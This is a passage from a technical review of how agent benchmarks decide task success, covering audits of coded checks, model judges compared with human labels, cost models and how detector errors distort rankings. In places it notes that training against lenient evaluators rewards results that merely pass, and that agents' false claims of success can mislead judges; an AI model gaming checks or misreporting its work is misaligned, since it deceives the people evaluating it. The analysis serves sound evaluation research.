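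The total also depends on who labels the runs. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to Claude Sonnet to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. The final labels for the other 46 runs come from the two models alone, so this audit of coded checks relies partly on model judges. Because the sample contained only runs that the checks had marked as failures, the audit doesn't measure how often the checks pass a run that failed.

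Two other audits produced similar figures. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed GPT-5.5's failures on 165 WebArena tasks under four combinations of prompting and step limit. They found 9 to 14 runs wrongly marked as failures in each combination.

Cui and colleagues reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld. One annotator found 37 runs wrongly marked as failures and another found 35, with 34 in common. They also checked every passing run and found no false positives.

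| Benchmark and agent | Failed runs | Correct work among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five benchmarks, several agents | 150 | 16 | 10.7% |
| WebArena-Lite, GPT-5.5 in four settings | 468 | 47 | 10.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 159 | 34 | 21% |

Cui and colleagues also tested a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Their published percentages imply that the checks wrongly failed 21 to 30 of its runs, or 8% to 11% of the 280 they marked as failures. The exact number is uncertain because the human labels should be the same for every judge, but the judges' percentages imply different numbers of truly successful runs, from 102 to 111.

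The higher share for Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't mean that the checks were stricter with it. A stronger agent leaves fewer genuine failures, so the wrongly failed runs make up more of the total. Let p be the agent's true success rate and r the check's recall. If the check never passes a failed run, the share of its failure verdicts that are wrong is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 imply a recall of about 0.86. At that recall, about 3% of failure verdicts would be wrong for an agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time, 21% for one that succeeds 65% of the time, and 56% for one that succeeds 90% of the time. The same check can therefore be good enough for the agents of 2024 but a poor guide to the remaining failures of a much better agent.

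### Why checks reject correct work

A check may look for evidence of success in only one place. One OSWorld-Verified task asks the agent to change Chrome's language to Korean. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this with shell commands instead of Chrome's settings menu, and the check marked the attempt as a failure. A check of the final state should accept any method of reaching it, but the expected state in this check was based on one particular method.

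Other checks accept too few forms of the right answer. In another task, the agent had to rename a photo of Mount Hua after the mountain it showed. The check accepted only "Mount Hua.jpg", "Huashan Mountain.jpg" and "Hua.jpg", so it rejected the agent's "Mount Huashan.jpg". Dong and colleagues found that a WebArena check failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations, because the check compared the answer with a fixed text.

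Sometimes the instruction is ambiguous. In one case, an agent was asked to add a column to a table that occupied columns A and B. It used column D, but the check looked only at column C. Cui and colleagues count the agent's work as correct, though a user might reasonably object to the empty column.

Gan and colleagues also found runs in which the agent reached the right result but ended the run in a way the check didn't accept. These runs were recorded as failures, even though the user would have had what they asked for.

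Tasks can be broken for different reasons. One OSWorld task asks for the battery percentage, but the virtual machine has no battery information. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a restaurant got a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors. A more flexible check wouldn't help in either case, so the developers have to repair or remove the task.

These errors are harder to find when a benchmark publishes only text logs. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots and left only the text of each run, GPT-5.5 found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10.

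### What the repaired versions changed

XLANG Lab announced a major repair of OSWorld in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* on 28 July 2025. Xie and colleagues, who maintain the benchmark, say the new version fixed examples that users had reported as faulty, and they ask developers to compare results only with the updated scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the release changed most of the task instructions and evaluation functions. Another 10% of the instructions have changed since, so "OSWorld-Verified" doesn't refer to one fixed set of tasks.

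The repair left errors behind. Cui and colleagues found their 34 wrongly failed runs in the repaired version, and Dong and colleagues also took their 57 OSWorld runs from it. Neither audit covers the original version, so it is hard to tell how much the repair helped.

WebArena also has a repaired version, WebArena Verified. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), it has audited tasks and reference answers, deterministic evaluators, and version-controlled benchmark data. One of the new evaluators checks the agent's final response, and the other checks for a particular network request, such as the message a browser sends to a website when someone submits a form.

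Checking network requests makes the verdict depend on how the agent does the task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares browser agents with agents that call a website's programming interface directly. An agent that calls the interface could post the right comment without producing the expected browser request, and would fail the check. To treat both kinds fairly, the comparison uses WebArena Verified's revised instructions but keeps the original checks of the answer or the website's state wherever those exist. WebArena Verified's evaluator may still be an improvement for ordinary browser agents, since a recorded request is precise evidence and easy to compare.

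Tasks in a repaired benchmark can also become unusable over time. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of WebArena Verified's 812 tasks because the other 23 needed a collection of Wikipedia pages that was no longer available to download.

### Wrong work that passes

Cui and colleagues found no false positives among about 202 passed runs, which suggests that fewer than 2% of OSWorld-Verified's passes were wrong for that agent. False positives are more common on some other benchmarks. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by four models on WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and a harder version of WorkArena. The official checks had a precision of 83.8%, meaning that the experts judged about one in six passed runs to be failures. Precision was 100% on WorkArena, 79% on WebArena and 25% on AssistantBench.

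WorkArena did well in both audits, but Abrich's experiments showed that its checks can miss unrequested changes to a form. The agents whose runs the experts reviewed may rarely have made such changes.

For *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses deliberately. They audited the official evaluators for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark with a separate deterministic evaluator for each task. All 82 tasks can run without a graphical display. The audit had three stages:

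1. A language model read about 43,000 lines of evaluator code and reported 723 suspected defects.
2. A second model tried to refute each report, and 158 survived.
3. The researchers ran test solutions for 70 of these through the real evaluators. The results confirmed 36 defects and refuted two. Most of the others were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' setup.

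In 27 of the 82 tasks, a confirmed defect makes the evaluator accept a wrong result or reject a correct one. Of the 158 reports that remained after the second stage, 91 described an evaluator that was too lenient and 29 described one that was too strict. One evaluator compared only five totals, so it gave full marks to a data pipeline that had assigned every transaction to an "unknown customer". Another passed a survival analysis that contained random numbers. The official checks of some benchmarks have also passed runs that solved nothing.

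The figure of 27 out of 82 counts exploitable or unfair evaluators, so it doesn't imply that a third of verdicts are wrong. Zhang and colleagues constructed solutions to expose flaws in the code, whereas Cui and colleagues reviewed what an agent actually did in the OSWorld-Verified audit, where every error was a wrongly failed run. The two findings are compatible because an evaluator with a serious flaw can still judge every real run correctly if no agent produces the wrong result that it accepts. An agent is more likely to produce such a result when developers train it against the evaluator, because training rewards any result that passes.

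### Testing a check before relying on it

Benchmark designers can look for errors in their checks before using them to score agents. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains tasks in materials science programs, most of which don't let other software read their state. Its checks therefore use text recognition and pixel analysis on the screen, which makes mistakes more likely.

To test the checks, they ran every task's check on the final states from all 20 tasks in the same program, which gives 400 combinations per program. A check should pass a good result for its own task and reject the results of the other 19. For whole-task success, recall was 100% in all five programs and precision ranged from 94% to 100%.

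The method takes little extra work, because researchers can reuse existing runs, and it quickly exposes a check that passes almost anything. But the results of other tasks are mostly easy to reject. If a phone benchmark ran its check for the 6:00 PM alarm on the final states of timer and stopwatch tasks, the check would probably reject them all. It might still wrongly pass an alarm for 6:00 AM, but the method would reveal this only if another task asked for one. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because a check that always answered "fail" would be right in roughly 95% of the combinations.

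Before using τ²-bench's official verdicts as labels, Zhang and colleagues tested its checks on near-misses, which were reference solutions with one step missing or one value slightly changed. They also added harmless steps to some solutions to see if the checks still accepted them. The check accepted every correct version and rejected every wrong one on only 89 of 146 tasks.

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) test the checks before and after the agents run. Their tasks involve office records that change while the agent is working, such as the location of a clinic appointment. Before an evaluation, a scripted correct run has to pass, and scripted runs with a known weakness have to fail. After each real run, separately written code recomputes the verdict from the saved evidence, so a bug in the original check is less likely to go unnoticed.

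They then corrupted some records on purpose. The system accepted none of the 26 corrupted runs in one set, which its designers had based on the benchmark's written rules. In a second set, which came from outside the system, it caught 25 of 39. Simple checks of the logs caught only four of these, so the extra code helped considerably. A test set may therefore make a check look more reliable than it is if the check's designers could have predicted the errors in the set.

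### How model judges compare with people

Lù and colleagues also tested 12 model judges on the runs their experts labelled. The table shows some of their results as counts per 100 runs that truly succeeded.

| Detector | Successes recognised | Failures wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Official coded checks | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90 | 50 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 82 | 75 |

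The judges found many successes that the coded checks missed, but accepted more than three times as many failures. None had a precision above 70%. They were much worse at detecting harmful side effects. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported them, it was right only about 7% of the time.

The expert labels may be too generous. Two experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs both had labelled. But Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts had marked as successes and considered eight to be failures by their own guidelines. If Rosset and colleagues are right, the official checks missed fewer real successes than the table suggests, and the judges passed more failures.

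*OpenComputer* compares a coded check with a model judge on 120 runs of desktop tasks, using the same list of requirements for both. The coded check agreed with human verdicts on 113 runs and the judge on 95. The judge did especially badly when agents worked in a terminal window, because a screenshot shows only part of the text. However, the benchmark's developers wrote the coded checks and designed the tasks so that code could verify them.

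Other judges look better in their developers' tests. The data-generation system *ANCHOR* (2026) uses a model to decide whether a run succeeded, and the model agreed with human reviewers on 87 of 100 runs. WebJudge, the evaluator for the live-website benchmark Online-Mind2Web, reportedly agreed with people on 85.7% of runs. It extracts the key points of a task, rates each screenshot for relevance, and judges the run from the most relevant screenshots and the full list of actions. An older judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, which looks at up to 30 screenshots without sorting them, agreed on 78.7%.

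Rosset and colleagues retested both judges in April 2026, along with their own judge, the Universal Verifier. The Universal Verifier writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion separately so that evidence for one doesn't displace evidence for another. The table shows the results on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs that at least two outside annotators labelled. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, and the false negative rate is the share of successful runs that it failed.

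| Judge | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 48% | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 74% | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 64% | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 74% | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 88% | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

WebJudge's accuracy was more than 20 points lower here than in its developers' test, probably in part because of the mix of runs. The agent was a small model that rarely succeeded, and the published rates imply only 17 successes among the 106 runs. A lenient judge therefore had 89 failures it could wrongly pass, while one that always answered "fail" would have been 84% accurate. Rosset and colleagues also treat unrequested extras and unsupported claims more strictly than some earlier researchers do.

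The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. Replacing the older judges' models with GPT-5.2 also made those judges stricter, as well as more accurate on these runs. On another 140 runs, the same replacement lowered the WebVoyager judge's false positive rate from 45% to 10% but raised its false negative rate from 24% to 44%. Results on the 140 runs are biased towards the Universal Verifier because Rosset and colleagues used those runs while designing it, so the 106 outside runs are the better test.

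The Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.58 is about as high as the kappa between the annotators (0.53 to 0.57). The annotators also changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts after reading the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure. They may have overlooked real mistakes in long runs at first, or a confident explanation may have persuaded them. The experiment can't show which happened, but it shows that a person's first verdict isn't a perfectly stable standard.

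A model judge can give different verdicts on the same input. In MCP-Atlas, a benchmark outside GUI work, one model judges the answers to all 500 tasks. Zhang and colleagues gave it the same input twice, at the setting that should make its output most predictable, and its verdict changed on 72 tasks. It also rejected correct answers to 47 tasks after a change of wording. A coded check's errors are repeatable, which makes them easier to find and fix.

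### Whether the agent's own account sways the judge

Agents usually explain their actions as they go and report the result at the end. This text may help a model judge identify what the agent was trying to do, but a false claim of success may also lead the judge to mark a failed task as successful. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer for this reason.

Cui and colleagues compared two judges that differ mainly in their inputs. ZeroGUI receives only screenshots, while FullTrajEval receives the same screenshots plus the agent's responses and actions. The table shows their accuracy on the OSWorld-Verified runs, measured against human labels.

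| Agent | Benchmark | Screenshots only | With the agent's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AndroidWorld | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld-Verified | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidWorld | 88.8% | 87.1% |

The text helped slightly when the agent was strong and hurt slightly when it was weak. Cui and colleagues attribute the loss to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning. The differences are only one or two runs on AndroidWorld and four or five on OSWorld-Verified, so none of them means much alone, but the pattern is the same on both benchmarks.

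A judge with less visual evidence may depend more on the text. Lù and colleagues removed both the final screenshot and the structured description of the final page from their GPT-4o mini judge, leaving only the written record of the run. Precision fell only from 64.5% with the screenshot to 60.7% with neither, and recall from 78.3% to 73.9%. This suggests that the judge reached most of its verdicts without much help from the final page.

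Instead of removing the agent's text, Cui and colleagues have a model rewrite it as a plain summary of what appeared on the screen and what the agent did, without its plans and opinions. When they gave their evaluator the original reasoning instead, its agreement with the coded checks fell from 85.0% to 82.8% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and by only 0.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Universal Verifier scores each run once from the actions alone and again with the screenshots. If the scores differ, the agent may have claimed something that the screen contradicts, and the verifier gives priority to the screenshots.

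### Scoring a judge against an imperfect check

If a coded check is sometimes wrong, a judge loses credit whenever it corrects the check. Suppose the judge is right on a share a of runs, the check is wrong on a share e, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the judge's measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

A perfect judge (a = 1) would score 1 − e against the checks. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's OSWorld-Verified runs, the checks were wrong on 34 of 361, or 9.4%, so even a perfect judge would appear only 90.6% accurate. Cui and colleagues' evaluator is 92.9% accurate by human labels, so the formula predicts about 85% against the checks, close to the actual 83.1%.

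These checks erred only by marking correct work as failed, so most of the evaluator's apparent false positives were successes that the checks had missed. The evaluator's precision was 79.2% measured against the checks but 94.0% against the human labels, while its recall hardly changed. A developer who saw only the 79.2% figure might make the evaluator stricter, causing it to repeat the checks' mistakes.

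These errors affect comparisons between judges less. Cui and colleagues tested eight evaluators on these runs and got the same ranking with each set of labels. Imperfect checks can therefore still show which of two judges is better if the difference is fairly large and neither judge tends to make the same errors as the checks.

The coded checks agreed with human labels on about 91% of these runs. The best judge that only read the recorded run reached 84.7%, and the evaluator that could also inspect the computer did slightly better than the checks. The human labels probably favour the checks a little, because Cui and colleagues kept the check's verdict whenever their annotators disagreed. On OSWorld-Verified, a pass from the coded check is therefore strong evidence of success, while a failure is worth rechecking. On WebArena, where a fifth of the passes may also be wrong, neither verdict is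 reliable enough to use without review.

Instead of reviewing every run by hand, people can review only the runs where two detectors disagree. The check and Cui and colleagues' evaluator disagreed on about 61 of the 361 runs. Judging by the published precision figures, these included nearly all of the runs wrongly marked as failures. Such a review can't find errors that both detectors make, so Dong and colleagues also had people label 30 of the runs on which their two models agreed. A benchmark could do the same with a random sample of the runs on which its detectors agree.

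## What each approach costs to build, run and maintain

Developers of very different detectors call their methods scalable, partly because they want to scale different things. Chen and colleagues want to add tasks to SPA-Bench without writing a program for each one. Rawles and colleagues are concerned with the number of runs, and object that human judges "scale poorly". The developers of *AndroidDaily* want to cover more apps, and argue that coded checks are hard to extend to commercial apps that hide their state.

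Once written, a coded check costs almost nothing per run, but developers may have to write new code for a new app. A model judge can often handle a new app with little extra work, although each verdict costs money.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a benchmark has T tasks and needs R verdicts over its lifetime. If B is the cost of building the detector for one task, U is the cost of maintaining it, and V is the cost of one verdict, then

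total cost = T × (B + U) + R × V.

If each app needs its own code, T has to count every combination of task and app.

The table applies the formula to a benchmark with 100 tasks. All the figures are illustrative, including a labour cost of $50 an hour.

| | Coded check | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Build cost per task | $100 (2 hours) | $10 (12 minutes) |
| Upkeep per task | $50 (1 hour) | $5 (6 minutes) |
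| Total for 100 tasks, without verdicts | $15,000 | $1,500 |
| Cost per verdict | $0 | $0.05 |

The coded check costs $13,500 more to build and maintain than the judge but saves five cents per verdict, so it becomes cheaper after 13,500 / 0.05 = 270,000 verdicts. Tran and colleagues needed just over 20,000 verdicts to test 13 agents, and at that scale the judge would cost much less. Reinforcement learning can require hundreds of thousands of verdicts, which could make the coded check cheaper.

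The example leaves out the one-off cost of testing the judge. *AndroidDaily* tested its judge against 879 runs that people labelled in three rounds of review. If each review took five minutes, labelling would take about 220 hours and cost $11,000 at the example's rate. Adding this to the judge's cost would lower the break-even point to about 50,000 runs. However, developers can reuse a tested judge on many later tasks, whereas most coded checks work for only one.

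### Recording demonstrations

*Android in the Wild* contains 715,142 episodes. If each took only one minute to record, the total would be about 11,900 hours. Rawles and colleagues list 30,378 different tasks, so the average would be about 24 minutes per task. Only part of that time should count toward evaluation, because developers also use the recordings to train agents.

Longer tasks take more work. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for testing model judges on long desktop tasks, reports that its annotation vendor spent an average of 4 hours annotating each of 850 human trajectories, 1.7 hours reviewing it, and 15 minutes checking how the developers had categorised possible mistakes. The screen recordings total only 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each. Most of the labour therefore went into other work, such as designing the tasks, which came in pairs that differed only slightly.

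### Writing coded checks

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for a benchmark with coded checks. It has 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web. Thirty graduate students spent about 2,400 hours annotating them and another 400 double-checking, an average of 9.3 hours per task.

These hours cover more than writing the checks. For each task, an annotator wrote the instruction, the code that sets up the starting state and the code that judges the result. A second annotator looked for ambiguities, and the team confirmed that the check accepted a correct run and rejected some failed ones. A benchmark with a model judge would still need the instruction and the starting state, so only part of the 9.3 hours should count when comparing detectors.

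The checking code can be short. According to Sun and colleagues, AndroidLab has about 3,000 lines of evaluation code for 138 tasks, an average of 22 lines per task. Finding where an app stores the relevant data and testing the code can take much longer than writing it. Rawles and colleagues note that a check takes more effort to write if it has to work for randomly generated values.

When a benchmark can't read the data in existing apps, its builders may have to make their own. Shen and colleagues made 18 apps, including a bank, a shop and a ride-hailing service, and 180 of the 300 tasks use them. They describe the 2,400 hours as annotation, so that figure may not include the time spent building these apps.

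### Adding more apps

AnyAppBench shows how quickly the number of checks grows when each task has to work in several apps. Its 100 task templates become 520 combinations of task and app, each with its own setup and checking code. Of these, 410 involve the 41 apps that Tran and colleagues added to AndroidWorld's original 11.

At the illustrative rates above, 520 coded checks would cost $78,000 to build and maintain. A model judge could use the same guidelines in every app, so the developers would write only 100 sets, for $1,500. The 20,280 verdicts would cost about another $1,000. The real gap would be smaller, because developers can reuse code between tasks in the same app, and the judge would need testing. Still, the potential savings make model judges attractive to people who want to cover more apps.

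Most model judges still need some human work for each task, such as choosing SPA-Bench's key components or writing AndroidDaily's guidelines. AutoEval reduces B almost to zero by having a language model write the conditions.

### The price of a verdict

Action matching and coded checks use so little computing power that V is close to zero. For model judges, the main cost is usually tokens, the small pieces of text or image data that a model processes. Shi and colleagues compared the token use of a judge that sees only the first and last screenshots with that of their Interactive Reward Agent (IRA).

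| Model | Screenshot judge | IRA, median | IRA, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,050 | 14,900 | 59,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,110 | 23,800 | 120,000 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2,980 | 25,900 | about 139,100 |

With GPT-5.5, the median IRA verdict uses about five times as many tokens as a screenshot verdict, but the average IRA verdict uses nearly 20 times as many. The average is the right figure for a budget. Ten thousand IRA verdicts would use about 595 million tokens, while an estimate based on the median would be only 149 million.

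The mean is probably so high because a few inspections take many steps. IRA averaged 3.3 steps with GPT-5.5 and could take up to 30. In the run where it had to read a price from a receipt, it took 17 steps, partly because it kept failing to open the image.

Long inspections are especially expensive because the model normally rereads the earlier steps each time it chooses a new one. If every step added the same amount of text and nothing was dropped, the model would read 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units over three steps and 153 units over seventeen, about 25 times as many. The actual growth should be slower because IRA keeps only the five most recent screenshots.

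By Shi and colleagues' figures, IRA with GPT-5.5 uses more tokens than the screenshot judge but gets 8.4 more verdicts right per 100. Each additional correct verdict therefore takes about 670,000 extra tokens, which would cost about $1.30 at an illustrative $2 per million. That seems like good value for a published comparison of agents, but the cost could add up quickly in training.

Token counts are a poor guide to cost when the models differ. AutoEval's judge uses two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap model, and takes about eight rounds and roughly 55,000 tokens to evaluate a run. Sun and colleagues put the cost at $0.0224 per run. Tran and colleagues used the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose why agents had failed. The recorded calls averaged fewer than 9,500 tokens, but they estimate that 4,529 runs cost at least $97, or about $0.021 each, leaving out some preliminary calls.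 This judge also didn't decide success, but reading a run to diagnose a failure is similar work.

Developers can cut costs by calling the expensive model only when they need it. SPA-Bench's text check avoids about a third of model calls in English and two thirds in Chinese. *MemU-Bench* (2026) uses code when it can read an app's database and calls a vision-language model for the minority of tasks where it can't. Tran and colleagues' diagnostic judge starts with the last three screenshots at reduced resolution and examines the full run if those are inconclusive.

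### What the agent's run costs

Judging a live run also means paying for the run, which can cost much more than the judge. M3A, the most successful agent on SPA-Bench, cost about nine cents per step in 2024, so a ten-step run cost about 90 cents. Replacing a two-cent judge with a free coded check would have saved little. The saving matters more in reinforcement learning, where developers often run a small agent on their own hardware.

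Devices and supervision add to the cost. Chen and colleagues could run up to eight emulators on one machine with 24 processor cores and 64 GB of memory. *AndroidDaily* uses physical phones, and a person watches each run in case the screen turns off or the system interrupts the agent. Each run can last up to 40 minutes, so one agent's 350 runs could take up to 233 hours. The supervision would probably cost more than the model judge, even if one person could watch several phones at once.

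Offline action matching avoids these costs, which is its clearest financial advantage over the other approaches, including coded checks.

### Keeping a detector working

An app update can break a detector without producing an error message. If the app starts storing alarms in a different database table, a coded check might mark every run as a failure, making the agents seem worse than before. Running a scripted correct solution before each evaluation, as WorkArena allows, would reveal the problem. Benchmarks that use offline recordings continue to produce scores after the app changes, but these are scores for an interface that people no longer use.

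| Change | What may stop working | What should still work |
|---|---|---|
| A button moves or gets a new label | Rules that look for particular screen elements | Checks of stored data, and usually model judges |
| The app stores its data differently | Coded checks that read the data | Detectors that use the screen |
| An account expires | Live runs that need the account, whatever the detector | Offline action matching |
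| A commercial app refuses to run on an emulator | Live runs on emulators, and checks that need the emulator's access to app data | Offline action matching, and model judges on physical phones |
| A company withdraws the judging model | Model judges and evidence-seeking evaluators | Action matching and coded checks |

Benchmark designers can prevent many of these failures by keeping the software at fixed versions. AndroidWorld and AnyAppBench both do this for their apps, and Tran and colleagues publish checksums so other researchers can confirm they have the same files. AndroidWorld's apps also need no login, so no accounts can expire. This keeps U low, but the benchmark's apps gradually fall behind the versions people use.

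Commercial apps are harder to keep constant between tests because much of their content comes from the company's servers. *AndroidDaily* controls the app versions and prepares standard accounts, but warns that updates, personalised content and A/B tests, in which a company shows different designs to different users, can still affect the results. It treats the success rates as a snapshot and recommends comparing only agents tested in the same period.

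The accounts also need resetting. SPA-Bench restores installed apps, settings and login details from emulator snapshots. A snapshot can't undo a change on a company's server, so if an agent subscribes to a channel, someone has to unsubscribe before the next round of tests. Some commercial apps may require physical phones, which are harder to restore in full. Physical phones also usually prevent adb from reading apps' private data, so a check that worked on an emulator may not work on a phone.

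Model judges need less repair when a layout changes, but they depend on a model that the benchmark's developers may not control. If the model's provider withdraws it, the developers have to choose another and test the judge again, since a new model can be stricter or more lenient. Retesting a judge that reads recordings takes much less work if the developers have saved runs with human labels. An evidence-seeking evaluator also needs the device's final state, which the developers would have to save or rebuild.

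Maintenance also includes replacing tasks. Shen and colleagues plan to release *OS-Omni* in waves of 300 tasks, because agents improve and old tasks can leak into training data. If later waves take as much work as the first, each will require about 2,800 hours. A team that replaces its tasks this often has less time to recoup the work put into each coded check, so the number of runs per task matters as much as the total.

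The table compares the approaches for a benchmark of ordinary phone tasks. The ratings are approximate, and the cost per verdict excludes the cost of running the agent.

| Approach | Build cost | Cost per verdict | Upkeep | Reach across apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline action matching | Moderate: record and review each task | Almost nothing | Low, but recordings become outdated | Wide: any app that people can record |
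| Coded check of stored state | High: write and test code, often for each app | Almost nothing | Low with fixed apps, high with changing ones | Narrow: apps with readable data |
| Hybrid of text check and model judge | Moderate: choose key text for each task | Low: many runs never reach the model | Moderate: the expected text may change | Wide |
| Model judge on a recorded run | Low per task, plus the cost of testing the judge | About two cents in the reported examples | Moderate: retest when the model changes | Wide |
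| Evidence-seeking evaluator | Low per task, plus tools and testing | Often several times that of a screenshot judge | Moderate to high: model, tools and saved device states | Wide in principle, but it has less to inspect in closed apps |

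## Do detection errors change scores and rankings?

A detector that makes mistakes could still rank agents correctly if its mistakes affected every agent in the same way. Researchers disagree about how far this holds. Zhang and colleagues write that LlamaTouch's average success rate of 8.67% "closely aligns with the results of human validation", which gave 6.14%. Their detector also ranked all four agents correctly. But *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* warns that evaluation faults produce "leaderboards that mis-rank systems".

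False positives and false negatives can cancel out, but at fixed error rates they do so at only one success rate. On 70 open-ended runs, Chen and colleagues' model judge made two errors of each kind, so its total of 24 successes was correct. A stronger agent would give the judge more successes to miss and fewer failures to wrongly pass. With the same error rates, an agent that truly succeeded 90% of the time would score about 83%.

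### From the true success rate to the reported one

Let p be an agent's true success rate and q the rate that the detector reports. Let Se be the detector's recall, also called sensitivity, and Sp (specificity) the share of failed runs that it recognises. The detector reports a success either when it recognises a real one or when it passes a failure, so

q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p).

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (Se + Sp − 1)p + (1 − Sp), and solving for p gives

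p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The correction works only if Se + Sp is greater than 1, meaning the detector does better than guessing.

The Interactive Reward Agent (IRA) with GPT-5.5 had an Se of 0.776 and an Sp of 0.953 in Shi and colleagues' tests. An agent that truly succeeds on 90% of tasks would therefore score

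0.776 × 0.9 + 0.047 × 0.1 ≈ 0.703, or about 70%.

An agent that truly succeeds on 80% of tasks would score 63%. The gap between any two agents is multiplied by Se + Sp − 1 (Youden's index, J), which is 0.729 here, so a ten-point gap shrinks to about seven points.

A lenient detector distorts scores differently. When Wang and colleagues ran the model stage of SPA-Bench's detector with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it correctly classified 98% of successful runs but only about 60% of failed ones. The table applies the formula to both detectors.

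| True success rate | Score from IRA | Score from the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 46% |
| 50% | 41% | 69% |
| 80% | 63% | 87% |
| 90% | 70% | 92% |

The lenient judge gives the strongest agent a nearly correct score, but its scores for the top two agents differ by less than six points. It also gives a mediocre score to an agent that almost always fails. Both detectors still rank all four agents correctly. If Se and Sp are the same for every agent and J is positive, detection errors can reverse a ranking only through random variation.

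### When the error rates differ

The assumption of equal error rates can easily be wrong. For example, a detector may check for evidence that only the settings menu leaves. If a better agent often changes settings with shell commands instead, the detector will miss more of that agent's successes.

Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, separates this effect from ordinary shrinkage. For agents A and B, the reported gap is

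q_B − q_A = J_A(p_B − p_A) + (Se_B − Se_A)p_B + (Sp_A − Sp_B)(1 − p_B).

The first term is the true gap after shrinkage. The other two terms are what B gains or loses from having different error rates. Differences in Se matter most when B usually succeeds, and differences in Sp matter most when it usually fails.

In the IRA example, suppose A truly succeeds on 80% of tasks and B on 90%. If the detector recognised 77.6% of A's successes but only 69% of B's, A would score 63.0% and B 62.6%. A difference of less than nine points in Se would put the worse agent first.

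The correction can't fix this ranking if it uses the same pair of error rates for both agents. It then applies the same increasing function to both scores, which changes the gap between them but not their order. With A's error rates, the formula gives 80% for A and 79% for B.

### Four agents on LlamaTouch

LlamaTouch's published results make it possible to check the assumption on phone agents. The counts below are reconstructed from percentages for each agent.

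| Agent | Success rate by human verdict | Success rate by LlamaTouch | Successes recognised | Failures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDroid | 14.0% | 14.8% | 51 of 69 | 22 of 423 |
| AppAgent | 6.7% | 10.9% | 31 of 33 | 23 of 462 |
| CoCo-Agent | 2.0% | 4.5% | 7 of 10 | 15 of 482 |
| AutoUI | 1.8% | 4.4% | 7 of 9 | 15 of 486 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the gap between the top two agents falls from 7.4 points to 3.9. If the detector had the same error rates for both agents, 	set to their combined rates, the formula would predict a gap of about 5.5 points. The rest of the narrowing comes from the detector recognising 94% of AppAgent's successes but only 74% of AutoDroid's. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent. The detector passed about 5% of failures for both agents.

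The smaller gap also makes the result less certain. AutoDroid's lead is almost four times its standard error when humans judge success, which is strong evidence that AutoDroid is better. The lead is less than twice its standard error when the detector judges, so a researcher who used only the detector couldn't confidently say which agent was better.

The detector put the bottom two agents, CoCo-Agent and AutoUI, in the correct order by accident. It passed 22 runs for each, and CoCo-Agent scored slightly higher only because it had three fewer judged runs. People found ten successes for CoCo-Agent and nine for AutoUI, so the human counts don't establish a real difference either.

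### Rankings across more agents and judges

In a broader test on phones, Wang and colleagues compared 30 judges with human labels on 24 combinations of benchmark and agent model, and ranked the combinations by success rate. The Spearman correlation between a judge's ranking and the human one ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. The success rates based on the judges' verdicts were off by an average of 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the judge, and some combinations moved by as many as 13 places in the ranking.

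The lenient judge from the earlier table had the largest average error, 17 points, but its rank correlation was still 0.92, roughly as the formula predicts for a judge that inflates low scores. The least accurate ranking came from a strict judge, AndroidArena's method with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognised only 67% of successes.

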